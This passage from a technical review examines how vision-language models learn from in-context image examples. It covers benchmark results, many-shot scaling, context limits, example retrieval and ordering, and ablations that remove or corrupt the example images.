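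Both models' accuracy changed unevenly across the six levels. Qwen3-VL-32B's gain came almost entirely from two of them. Its score rose from 24.0% to a best of 63.0% with made-up words, and from 41.3% to a best of 83.4% on analogies. It gained less than two points on perception and imitation, and no number of examples improved its judgements of beauty and forgery. Ovis-U1's accuracy on perception tasks dropped from 54.8% to 6.9%, which accounts for about half of its overall decline.

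Xu and colleagues blame interference between text and images in models that produce both. This explanation fits Ovis-U1 but not BAGEL or UniWorld-V1. BAGEL's average rose from 52.8% to a peak of 59.3%, and UniWorld-V1's from 48.1% to 53.9%. InternVL3.5-8B, which produces only text, gained almost nothing.

Size made little difference among the Qwen3-VL models. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 60.9% to 73.5% and had a learning efficiency of 9.5 points, compared with 7.0 for the 32-billion version. In the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the 7-billion model's efficiency was 0.3 points and the 32-billion model's was 6.0. If there is a size threshold, it has probably fallen as training has improved.

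The zero-shot ranking was also much more informative than in 2024. The 11 models in the main UniICL-Bench table rank in nearly the same order by zero-shot average as by learning efficiency, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical orders). The sample is small and includes several related models, and both measures come from the same benchmark, whereas the LLaVA-Next finding compared different benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that the earlier mismatch arose partly because developers had trained some models on one image at a time.

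| Model | Average zero-shot accuracy | Average peak | Average learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.3% | 75.6% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.9% | 73.5% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.8% | 68.5% | 6.0 |
| BAGEL | 52.8% | 59.3% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9% | 53.5% | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.9% | 49.5% | −1.7 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 48.1% | 53.9% | 1.3 |
| Ovis-U1 | 47.4% | 47.4% | −13.2 |

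Some VL-ICL Bench tasks have become too easy for strong models. Huang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan gave three models a five-name version of the naming task, with one, two or four examples per name. GPT-4.1 scored 96.5%, 100% and 100%, and Doubao-1.5 scored 97.5%, 99.5% and 100%. The open Qwen3-VL-30B rose from 19.5% without examples to 80.0%, 95.0% and 98.5%.

The Meituan team calls Qwen3-VL's 98.5% a tie with LLaVA-OneVision-72B's 98.7%, but the two tests were different. The original test has two names, while the version used for Qwen3-VL has five and picks examples that resemble the query. Its prompt apparently also lists the possible names, since accuracy without examples was 19.5% and a model that had to invent a name would score zero. The result still shows that models well behind today's leaders can link new names to pictures almost perfectly, but with scores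 this close to 100%, the test can't rank newer models.

Xu and colleagues report the newest average across all six VL-ICL Bench tasks with text answers. Their trained version of BAGEL has an average peak accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-4V and 64.4% for LLaVA-OneVision-72B. These differences are well within the sampling error, especially if GPT-4V answered only 50 queries on several tasks.

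Results on specialised material are more mixed. *QCalEval* (2026) tests models on plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. With five examples instead of none, Gemini's score rose from 44 to 85, and Google's open Gemma-4-31B rose from 49 to 82. All seven closed models improved on every measure. But on one question type, prompts with several example images lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 18.4 points and Qwen3.5-35B's by 16.7. On another question type, a single example helped nearly all models.

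*QCalEval* concludes that the number of images alone doesn't explain the harm, because other models improved under the same conditions. Their improvement shows that the examples contain useful information, but it doesn't rule out that the number of images overloaded the Qwen models.

Smaller gains are also common. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) tested seven models with up to five examples and found a median gain of 6.1 points on its visual part and 7.2 on its language part. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only modestly at spotting the odd shape as the number of examples increased from one to four.

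### Hundreds of examples

A test that stops at eight shots can miss most of the improvement a model could make with more examples. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples from 14 datasets, including sets of skin disease images, satellite images and X-rays. Gemini's accuracy at telling four eye conditions apart was 25.8% with no examples, about two points higher with 20, and 55.0% with more. Its accuracy on EuroSAT rose by about 7 points with ten examples and by 38 points at its best.

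In the arithmetic puzzle, one or two examples can establish that a question mark means plus. These tasks have more to learn, since no two photographs show everything that distinguishes one eye disease from another. Each new example can add information, so accuracy would ideally keep rising with the number of examples.

Gemini's accuracy often grew by a similar amount each time the number of examples increased tenfold. Jiang and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against $\log_{10}(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of examples, and fit a straight line through the zero-shot score. They call the slope of this line data efficiency. Gemini's slope was 6.9 points on a dataset with seven skin diseases.

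GPT-4o's curves were less regular. On many datasets, its accuracy dropped sharply with the first examples and then recovered. On pet breed images, its best score was 11 points above zero-shot, yet the slope of its curve was −3.7. A test with only a few shots would have suggested that examples lowered its accuracy.

The two open models in the study, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit from the examples. Zong and colleagues also tested five open models with up to 64 examples. IDEFICS-9B-Instruct kept improving at reading text, from 28.0% with eight examples to 33.5% with 64, but LongVA fell from 17.5% to 5.5%. InternLM-XComposer2 scored 0% on the arithmetic puzzle with 16, 32 and 64 examples. Recent results for Gemma-4 show that open models can now learn from several image examples, but not how they would do with hundreds.

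In their many-shot tests, Jiang and colleagues put up to 50 queries in one prompt to save money, and found that this alone raised zero-shot accuracy on several datasets. One reason is that a model's answers to earlier queries can serve as examples for later ones. An accuracy curve that starts from such a zero-shot score therefore isn't directly comparable with one from single queries.

### How many images fit in a prompt

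Each image takes up part of the context window, the maximum amount of input a model can handle. For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, the number of tokens is roughly

$$T = (n+1)(mv+q)+i$$

where $m$ is the number of images in each item, $v$ the tokens per image, $q$ the text tokens per item and $i$ the tokens in the instruction. The query accounts for the extra item. The next table uses the figures that Zong and colleagues list for two older models and ignores the text, so the real limits are somewhat lower.

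| | LLaVA-Next | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 576 | 256 |
| Context window in the tests | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Most shots with one image per item | 6 | 31 |
| Most shots with two images per item | 2 | 15 |
| Length of training inputs | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Most shots within that length, one image per item | 2 | 7 |

LLaVA-Next's context window cannot hold eight examples, which helps explain why its accuracy at counting objects fell from 25.2% with one example to 0.2% with eight. But its accuracy at reading text collapsed with the first example, when the prompt's two images took up only 1,152 tokens.

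To separate the effect of window length from the ability to learn, Zong and colleagues used SelfExtend, which changes how a model encodes positions so that it can accept longer inputs without further training. They extended the windows of LLaVA-Next and VILA-7B from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On the naming task, LLaVA-Next's peak accuracy rose from 37.2% to 51.0% and VILA's from 38.2% to 54.0%, though copying one of the two names at random would do about as well. The other three tasks changed little, and LLaVA-Next still never exceeded 1% at reading text once it saw examples. Zong and colleagues conclude that a long context is necessary for learning from many examples but not sufficient. The results for LongVA, which has a window of more than 200,000 tokens, support the claim that it is not sufficient.

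Newer models have larger context windows but often use more tokens for each image to capture finer detail. In the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, each demonstration added about 2,600 tokens to LLaVA-OneVision's prompt, so a window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 48 demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues could fit almost 2,000 examples into Gemini's million-token window only because each example took up no more than about 500 tokens. They couldn't test as many examples with GPT-4o, which had a 128,000-token window and was more likely to time out on long prompts. They left out Claude 3 Opus because it accepted at most 20 images per request.

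Time is often the tighter limit. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how long LLaVA-OneVision took to answer one query:

| Shots | Tokens in the prompt | Accuracy | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,557 | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 23,318 | 56.9% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 44,027 | 58.2% | 2.38 |
| 32 | 84,959 | 58.9% | 3.48 |

The paper describes accuracy as increasing in proportion to the number of examples, but nearly all of the gain came by the eighth. Using 32 examples instead of eight took three and a half times as long and raised accuracy by two points. Almost all of the time went into processing the prompt before the first token. Xu and colleagues found a similar slowdown for BAGEL, which took 1.3 seconds without examples and 7.6 seconds with eight.

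Yamaguchi and colleagues reduced the running time by splitting the examples into groups, running the model on each group in parallel and combining its predictions. In several cases, this was more accurate than putting every example in one long prompt. So examples can be less useful in a long prompt even when they all fit in the context window.

Testers can also fit in more examples by giving each image fewer tokens. They should then use the same image size at every number of shots, including zero, or the curve will mix the effect of the examples with the effect of less detailed images.

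## Choosing, ordering and annotating the examples

Two testers can run the same model on the same queries with eight examples each and still report different scores, because they put different examples in the prompt. Huang and colleagues, who divided few-shot tasks into Case I and Case II, write the procedure in a form that has a place for most of these choices:

$$C_q = \text{Retriever}(S, N, q), \qquad R_q = \text{VLM}([p_{\text{sys}},\ \text{Order}(C_q),\ p_{\text{instruct}},\ q])$$

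For a query $q$, the retriever takes $N$ examples from the pool $S$. The function Order arranges them, and the model returns the answer $R_q$. The two $p$ terms are instructions, one before the examples and one after. A shot curve varies only $N$. The tester also chooses the pool's source, whether the retriever uses the query, the order of the examples, how often each answer occurs among them, and whether they include reasoning or just an answer.

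### Finding examples that resemble the query

The simplest retriever draws examples at random. The usual alternative for images is RICES (Retrieval-based In-Context Example Selection), which Xu and colleagues already described as a default in their 2024 study of captions, photographs and unanswerable questions. It has four steps:

1. An encoder such as CLIP turns each picture in the pool into a vector, so that similar pictures get vectors pointing in similar directions.
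2. The same encoder turns the query picture into a vector.
3. A program computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and every vector in the pool. The value is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The $N$ examples with the highest values go into the prompt.

This method ignores the question. Suppose the query is a photograph of a red bus with the question "How many people are waiting?" RICES would favour another red bus, even if its question was about the colour. Xu and colleagues, who built UniICL-Bench, combine both kinds of similarity for the tasks where they match examples by their features:

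$$s(q,d) = \lambda \cos(v_q, v_d) + (1-\lambda)\cos(t_q, t_d)$$

Here $v$ is the vector of a picture, $t$ is the vector of its text, $d$ is a candidate example, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the second bus scores 0.9 on image and 0.3 on text, its total is 0.6. A crowded railway platform with a question about the number of passengers might score 0.5 on image and 0.9 on text, for a total of 0.7, so it would come first.

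*Gradient-free Task-Conditioned Retrieval for On-Device In-Context Learning* (2026) describes *MMICES* as filtering the pool by image similarity and then ranking the remaining examples by their text. In the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, examples with similar text helped more on one task, and examples with similar images helped more on another.

The examples closest to a query also tend to be close to each other, so eight of them may contain little more information than one. To avoid this, the UniICL-Bench team uses a determinantal point process, which scores a whole set of examples instead of each one separately. For two examples with relevance scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, whose pictures have cosine similarity $c$, the set's score is

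$$e^{16 s_1}\, e^{16 s_2}\,(1-c^2)$$

Two identical pictures have $c = 1$, so their score is zero however relevant they are. If the first example is already chosen, the second might be either a near-copy of it with relevance 0.7 and $c = 0.99$, or a different picture with relevance 0.6 and $c = 0.3$. The near-copy's higher relevance gives it an advantage of about a factor of 5, but its last factor is only 0.02, compared with 0.91 for the different picture, so the different picture scores much higher.

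*GRIP* (2026) trains a small retriever using feedback on how well a vision-language model does with the examples it is given. *ActICL* (2026) uses a model as an agent that searches for examples, with instructions to avoid "look-alike but irrelevant examples."

### When the examples contain the answer

Similar pictures often have the same answer, so retrieval can raise a score without the model learning the task. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) compares models given 16 retrieved examples with a vote that returns the most common answer among those examples and uses no vision-language model. The gains from retrieval resembled those from voting. When the researchers gave each label an equal share of the examples, both the models and the vote did worse. If 11 of the 16 pictures nearest to a query show Siamese cats, the answer "Siamese" is mostly due to the encoder that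 found them.

Voting is not enough for captions and open questions, where answers vary more. For these, the researchers built an "oracle" retriever, which picks examples whose answers resemble the query's true answer. It can't be used in practice because it needs the answer in advance, but it improved scores substantially. The researchers concluded that models can do a kind of soft copying when an example's answer is close to the right one.

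Copying also causes errors. Two questions in OK-VQA, the set that requires outside knowledge, both read "What kind of sign is this?" The answer is "political" for one photograph and "street" for the other. A retriever that matches questions by wording would rank each highly as an example for the other, and a model that copied the answer would be wrong.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* counts copying, matching and majority voting among the shallow strategies that can produce apparent gains. Balancing the labels, as that study does, makes majority voting useless. But if most of a hospital's scans are normal, balanced examples would hide that useful fact from the model.

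### FewMMBench: varied queries, similar examples

Dogan and colleagues compared random and retrieved examples on a larger scale. They tested 26 open models with zero, four and eight examples on multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, such as counting objects, recognising actions and working out what a pronoun refers to.

They chose the queries first, with a formula called a graph cut:

$$f(X) = \sum_{a \in X,\ b \notin X} \text{sim}(a,b) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{a,\,b \in X} \text{sim}(a,b)$$

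Here $X$ is the candidate subset, $a$ and $b$ are items in the pool, and $\text{sim}(a,b)$ is their similarity. The first sum is large if the chosen items resemble many of those left out, and so represent the pool. The second is large if the chosen items resemble each other, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that.

Take an invented pool of three dog pictures and two bus pictures. Two pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and a dog and a bus have 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$ and room for two pictures, the formula gives:

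| Chosen pictures | Similarity to the rest | Similarity within the choice | $f(X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | 2.2 | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| One dog and one bus | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Two buses | 0.6 | 3.8 | −3.2 |

The mixed pair wins. (The second sum includes each picture's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts each pair twice.)

Dogan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 for most tasks and 200 for the largest pools. Large values are needed in large pools because the first sum has many more terms than the second. Choosing 250 queries from a pool of 5,000 puts about 1.2 million pairs in the first sum and 62,500 in the second, a ratio of 19 to 1. In a pool of 30,000 the ratio is 119 to 1, so the penalty has to grow with the pool. In the smallest pool, of 505 items, the two sums have about the same number of terms, so with $\lambda = 50$ the selection depends almost entirely on variety. The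 queries there may include more unusual items than a random sample would.

For each query, Dogan and colleagues then retrieved the eight most similar items left in the pool, using CLIP features of the image and text together. They write in their introduction that the graph cut also balances relevance and variety among the examples, but in their detailed description it selects only the queries, and the examples are chosen by similarity alone.

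The next table has the average accuracy of five of the models. All but the last are instruction-tuned.

| Model | No examples | 4 random | 4 similar | 4 similar, with reasoning | 8 similar, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 82.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 71.9% | 66.6% | 67.4% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
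| InternVL2.5-4B | 73.5% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 70.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not instruction-tuned | 36.2% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.5% | 77.6% |

The full results list 23 models as instruction-tuned. Four random examples raised the accuracy of 11 of them, lowered that of another 11 and left one unchanged, and the average gain was 0.4 points. The three models not listed as instruction-tuned gained between 23 and 44 points. Two of those three scored below 20% without examples, which is worse than guessing on questions with two to four options, so much of their gain probably came from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program could read.

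Retrieving similar examples did no better than choosing them at random. With four examples, retrieval gave higher accuracy for 11 of the 26 models and lower accuracy for 15, with an average drop of 0.6 points. Going from four to eight examples did not consistently improve accuracy either.

### Lack of need or lack of ability

Dogan and colleagues suggest that models may fail to use the finer cues in retrieved examples, or that the query mostly determines their answers. The second explanation is probably right, since all nine tasks can be solved without examples. The small gains may therefore show only that the models did not need examples.

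Some tasks did leave room for improvement. Accuracy on questions about the order of events was mostly around 60% or lower, but examples rarely helped. The models presumably lacked the ability to follow events across several frames, which a few solved questions about other events can't supply.

There is also some evidence for a loss of ability. On captioning tasks, dos Santos and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make models rely less on examples. Separating the two explanations requires testing the same model on tasks that depend on the examples as well, which has been done for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Four examples raised its score by less than three points on FewMMBench. On the analogy tasks in UniICL-Bench, where only the examples reveal the rule, Xu and colleagues report that its score rose from 38.2% to 70.4%. On the made-up words it rose less, from 22% to 38%. At least for this model,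 the gain on FewMMBench was small largely because the model didn't need the examples.

In UniICL-Bench, Xu and colleagues also tried choosing examples at random for the tasks that normally match them by similarity. Their trained model's peak score fell by 1.5 points on tasks with text answers and by 13.3 points on tasks where it had to produce an image. A random example may be almost as useful as a similar one for answering a question about a photograph, but a poor guide to what an edited picture should look like.

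### Examples from another dataset

Most benchmarks take examples and queries from the same collection. Huang and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because someone with a new problem rarely has example questions and answers from the same source. They tested OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 on OK-VQA with examples from TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. Both datasets have short-answer questions about images, but the TextVQA examples did not show OK-VQA's style of answer.

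OpenFlamingo's accuracy on OK-VQA rose steadily with the number of shots when the examples also came from OK-VQA, and retrieved examples beat random ones. With examples from TextVQA, the gain was small or absent, and random examples beat retrieved ones. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the lost gain to the answer format. The TextVQA examples may also have led the models to look for writing in the pictures when the question was about something else.

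On ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions, some newer models did better with examples from another dataset than with examples from the same one. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, so their wording mattered less. The better source tended to be the same at every number of shots and for related models. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a version of it trained to reason both did better on A-OKVQA with examples from another dataset. But most of these scores were no better than those without examples, so they are weak evidence about which source teaches more.

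### Reasoning written into the examples

An example can include an explanation of how to reach its answer, which often helps language models on text problems. Dogan and colleagues tested such examples with explanations written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the model got an answer wrong, they gave it the right one and had it rewrite the explanation.

Their averages only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning lowered accuracy for every model they tested. With four similar examples, adding reasoning lowered the scores of 16 models and raised those of 10, with an average change of −0.4 points. The drop is clearer with eight examples and reasoning, where 25 of the 26 models did worse than with four examples and no reasoning. However, that comparison changes both the number of examples and the use of reasoning, and both changes make the prompt longer. Some models invented visual details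 or reasoned in circles until they hit the length limit, and others reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer.

Dogan and colleagues blame the models and not the examples, because three annotators gave a sample of 450 explanations an average quality of 4 out of 5. But the annotators judged the final answer correct in only 82.2% of the sample. If errors were spread evenly and independently, the chance that all eight examples in a prompt had correct answers would be

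$$0.822^8 \approx 0.21$$

About four in five eight-shot prompts would then contain at least one faulty example, compared with a little over half of four-shot prompts. Faulty examples could therefore explain part of the loss.

Huang and colleagues controlled for this using models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Answer-only examples conflict with what such a model has learned to produce, so the researchers also tested examples for which the model had first written its own reasoning. Adding the reasoning usually helped, most of all for LLaVA-CoT on M³CoT, where it raised the score with eight examples from 42.3% to 51.0%. But LLaVA-CoT scored 56.3% with no examples, so even the examples with reasoning lowered its score.

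The researchers then removed examples that the model answered incorrectly, supplied the datasets' own explanations, or did both. For the two models in their main comparison, the changes ranged from −2.4 to +2.2 points, with no consistent direction, so the quality of the explanations probably isn't the main problem. Retrieval didn't help these models either. Llama-3.2-11B did better with retrieved examples than with random ones on several datasets, but LLaVA-CoT, its reasoning-trained version, did worse with them. Huang and colleagues suggest that similar-looking questions can require different reasoning.

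They conclude that current models make little real use of examples. All of these tasks are solvable without any, so the objection to FewMMBench applies here as well, though less strongly. A worked solution to one science problem can teach a person a method for the next, and these models showed little sign of picking one up. (The experiments concern reasoning in the examples, which is separate from the effect of a model's own reasoning mode.)

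### SMMILE: examples written by doctors

Retrieval is unnecessary when people have chosen the examples by hand. For *SMMILE*, Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025) had medical experts write each query together with the examples meant to teach it. They recruited 21 experts and asked each for ten problems. Eleven of them, nine doctors and two medical students, completed the work. The benchmark has 111 problems in six specialties, with images such as X-rays, scans and microscope slides. Each problem has 2 to 19 examples, with an average of 3.65.

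Rieff and colleagues tested 15 models, using a language model to judge the free-text answers. Examples raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and GPT-4o did best, rising from 32.6% without examples to 49.9% with them. They calculated that copying the answer from a random example would score 27.9%, and seven of the 15 models scored lower than that even with examples. Doctors were stricter than the judge about some models. They accepted about 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers with examples, while the judge accepted 43%, perhaps because it overrated answers that copied the examples' phrasing.

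To find out how much a bad example matters, the researchers added one irrelevant example to each problem. In one version it came from anywhere in the dataset, and in another it came from the same specialty as the query. Nine open models took this test:

| Model | Original examples | One random example added | One from the same specialty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.8% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
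| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.6% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 23.7% | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 10.2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Average of all nine | 24.9% | 22.7% | 22.6% |

In *SMMILE*, adding one irrelevant example from the same specialty lowered scores by an average of 9.5% in relative terms, and some models lost much more. The abstract on the paper's NeurIPS 2025 page wrongly gives this average as a maximum ("up to 9.5%"). The average absolute loss was only a little over two points, while each model's score has a standard error of about four. The direction is fairly consistent, since a random example lowered the scores of eight of the nine models. But the test doesn't control for prompt length. The extra example also added an image, and a ninth or tenth relevant example might have lowered some scores too.

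The order of the examples has a larger effect. Rieff and colleagues took the 69 problems in which at least one example has the same answer as the query, and moved those examples around. Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the last example had the query's answer than when such examples came earlier. It was up to 47 points lower when the first example had it than when such examples came later. The researchers call this recency bias and describe the examples that share the query's answer as the most relevant ones. But a model that repeated the last answer in the prompt would produce the same pattern, and would score 100% whenever the last example matched. The result therefore shows that models are strongly influenced by the end of the prompt, but not that they learn more from a good example there.

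*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* reports similar evidence from ordinary tasks. With four retrieved examples, the statistical weight of an example's similarity to the query rose from 0.01 in the first position to 0.30 in the last.

### The stability track in UniICL-Bench

Xu and colleagues included tests of this kind in UniICL-Bench. In its stability track, the queries and scoring stay the same while the examples change in one of three ways. Random replacement swaps the chosen examples for others, reverse ordering reverses their sequence, and interference adds one to four levels of mismatched examples to a four-shot prompt.

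For each number of shots or level of noise $r$, they compute the average relative change

$$d(r) = \frac{100}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left|\frac{P'_m(r)-P_m(r)}{P_m(r)}\right|$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the normal score on metric $m$ and $P'_m(r)$ the score with altered examples. They then average $d$ over the whole range with the trapezoid rule, as for learning efficiency. A model that drops from 60 to 54 has a change of 10%, and so does one that rises from 60 to 66, because both depend on a detail that shouldn't matter. The results for tasks with text answers were:

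| Models | Random replacement | Reverse order | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of models that produce only text | 7.3% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Average of models that also produce images | 17.2% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| BAGEL | 7.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| BAGEL after training on UniICL episodes | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The choice of examples mattered more than their order. Randomly replacing examples changed BAGEL's scores by 22.0% on image-generation tasks.

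The small average effect of reversal is compatible with SMMILE, because order can still have large effects on single queries. Rieff and colleagues moved the one example that contained the answer into the most influential position. Reversal moves the examples without regard to their answers, so some queries gain while others lose, and these changes can offset each other in the score for each task. Reversal is also only one of 40,320 possible ways to order eight examples, and it changes nothing in a one-shot prompt.

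A low figure is not always good, either, since a model that ignored its examples would have 0% in every column. The trained BAGEL clearly does use its examples, since its accuracy on made-up words rises from 20% to 70%, but that makes its 2.1% under random replacement puzzling. Random examples shouldn't contain the query's made-up word, and a fall back to 20% on that task alone would push the average well above 2.1%. Perhaps the replacements kept the word and its meaning, or the track left such tasks out. The interference results are also hard to reconcile, because Xu and colleagues describe drops of 7.6% to 13.7% for the trained model as the noise increased, yet its average changes are 1.6% for text and 3.4% for images.

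### What a benchmark should report

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if papers described their prompts more fully. Papers should name the collection the examples come from and the method used to select them, including the encoder. They should also report the scores of programs that use only the examples' answers, as Rieff and colleagues did. For retrieved examples, such a program is a nearest-neighbour vote, and if it scores as well as the model, the benchmark has mostly tested the retriever.

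Evaluations need several random seeds for choosing the examples and separate runs for testing their order. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore different orders. Rieff and colleagues did so in SMMILE++, which shuffles the examples of SMMILE's problems into as many as 24 orders each, giving 1,038 prompts. But they calculate the uncertainty as if these were 1,038 separate problems, so the margin of error on GPT-4o's score falls from 4.7 points to 1.5 even though SMMILE++ uses only a subset of SMMILE's queries. A better calculation would average each query's scores across orders, then resample the queries, and report the variation between orders separately.

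Papers should also state whether all queries share one set of examples, because sharing can make the score vary much more from seed to seed. If 250 queries share four examples, one misleading example affects all 250, whereas with a separate random draw for each query, lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out in the average. Testing five draws in four orders each takes 20 runs. With eight examples, 250 queries and 1,500 tokens per image, that is about 68 million tokens, or roughly $540 per task at Fable 5.2's input price. Changing the draw and the order together in each of five runs costs about $135 and still measures the total spread, but not how much of it comes from the order.

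## Whether models use the images in the examples

A higher score with demonstrations doesn't show whether their images, questions or answers helped. The answers alone can raise the score when a model learns a format from them or copies a label from a retrieved demonstration. The simplest check is to delete the demonstration images, keep the text and run the same queries again. If the score doesn't change, the model didn't need those images.

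### Removing and corrupting parts of the prompt

Chen and colleagues ran this test and several others in their 2023 study of whether models truly learn from examples with images. The study was published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025. In their illustration, the demonstration is a photograph of a road sign with the question "What sign is this?" and the answer "Turn left". The query shows another sign and asks what it means.

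| Change to the prompt | What the model sees instead | What a drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the example images | The question and "Turn left", with no photograph | The model used the images, or their absence confused it |
| Blank the example images | A white rectangle with the same text | The model used what the images showed |
| Delete the query image | The full example, then a question about a missing sign | The model needs the picture in question |
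| Swap the answer for another answer to the same question | The same photograph with "No entry" | The model used the match between picture and answer |
| Swap the question | "What kind of food is this?" with "Turn left" | The model used the match between question and answer |
| Use a random word as the answer | The same photograph with "Hello" | The model took its kind of answer from the examples |

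Deleting the images from the examples can have a different effect from replacing them with blank ones. Deletion changes the layout of the prompt, and a model trained on alternating images and text may do badly for that reason alone. Blank images keep the layout but contain no information.

The next table shows results for two models built on Flamingo's design, with 16 randomly chosen examples. VQAv2 scores are percentages, and COCO scores use the CIDEr metric.

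| Change | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | IDEFICS, VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo, COCO | IDEFICS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 56.9 | 99.4 | 103.0 |
| Example images deleted | 53.4 | 55.4 | 98.4 | 85.8 |
| Example images blank | 53.1 | 55.0 | 97.9 | 95.5 |
| Query image deleted | 38.0 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Answers swapped | 52.1 | 56.2 | 97.4 | 52.7 |
| Questions swapped | 27.9 | 43.5 | n/a | n/a |
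| Random words as answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

OpenFlamingo did about as well without the example images as with them. On OK-VQA, it did slightly better without them (44.6% against 43.4%). Corrupting the text lowered scores far more, and the drop grew with the number of examples. With unrelated questions in the examples, OpenFlamingo's VQAv2 score fell from 41.5% with four examples to 20.0% with 32.

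The zeros in the last row show how strongly the answers in the prompt control the output. A model that sees 16 questions answered with random words, and then answers with a random word itself, has followed its examples closely, so the zeros don't mean that the models failed to learn. Both models still got almost 40% on VQAv2 without the query image, which shows how much a model can guess.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the content of the example images barely influences in-context learning. This fits OpenFlamingo, but not their own supplementary captioning results for IDEFICS. Deleting the example images lowered IDEFICS's score by 17 points, and giving each example image a caption from elsewhere cut its score in half. Mismatched captions could not have affected a model that ignored the images.

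### Whether the architecture is to blame

Chen and colleagues attributed the weak effect of the images to the way Flamingo-type models process them. These models are transformers, networks in which attention determines how much information each token takes from other tokens. In the cross-attention layers, text takes in information from images, but a mask limits each piece of text to the last image before it. In the self-attention layers, text takes in information from earlier text.

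In a 2-shot prompt, the query's text can therefore attend directly to the query image but not to the two example images. Information from the first example image can reach the query only through the first example's text, which takes it in at a cross-attention layer and passes it on at a self-attention layer.

To test this, the researchers hid the example images inside the network and compared its final internal state with that of a normal run. The two states were about 90% similar, while hiding the query image changed the state much more. This confirms that the example images had little influence on the output, but it doesn't show that the mask was the reason. The images might have had just as little influence in a model without a mask if the task didn't require them.

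Qwen-VL has no such mask, but it behaved similarly. On VQAv2, it scored 74.0%, 74.0% and 72.3% with four, eight and 16 full examples, and 75.6%, 74.3% and 75.9% after the researchers deleted the example images. IDEFICS, which does have the mask, still used the example images for captions. The mask may make example images harder to use, but it can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues mention training methods and data as other possible causes.

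### How the answer changes with the task

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* repeated the removal test with IDEFICS on twelve datasets. Its researchers also tried a swap that keeps the text but gives each example a random image. To compare the tasks, it helps to calculate how much of the gain from the examples disappears without their images:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_0}$$

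Here $A_{\text{full}}$ is the score with complete examples, $A_{\text{text}}$ the score with their text only, and $A_0$ the score with no examples. The share is near 0% when the text alone gives almost the whole gain, and near 100% when it gives almost none. The shares below come from the study's full results with 16 random examples.

| Dataset | No examples | Text only | Random images | Full examples | Image share |
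|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 6.7 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | 4% |
| OK-VQA (questions) | 10.3 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 | 4% |
| COCO (captions, CIDEr) | 38.9 | 78.0 | 28.4 | 103.7 | 40% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 17.0 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 23.9 | 103% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 40.0 | 39.2 | 6.7 | 49.7 | 108% |

On the question-answering sets, the images in the examples added two points or less. Most of the large gain on VQAv2 probably came from learning to give short answers, because the starting score of 6.7% is far too low for a model that can see the pictures. Captions improved with both the text and the images in the examples. In the two classification tasks, each example is a picture and a label such as "otter", and giving the labels without the pictures was no better than giving no examples.

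Replacing the example images with random ones hurt performance much more than removing them. On CIFAR-100, IDEFICS scored 6.7% with random images and 40.0% without examples, so the mismatched pairs misled it. In captions, it tended to use the most common phrases in the examples.

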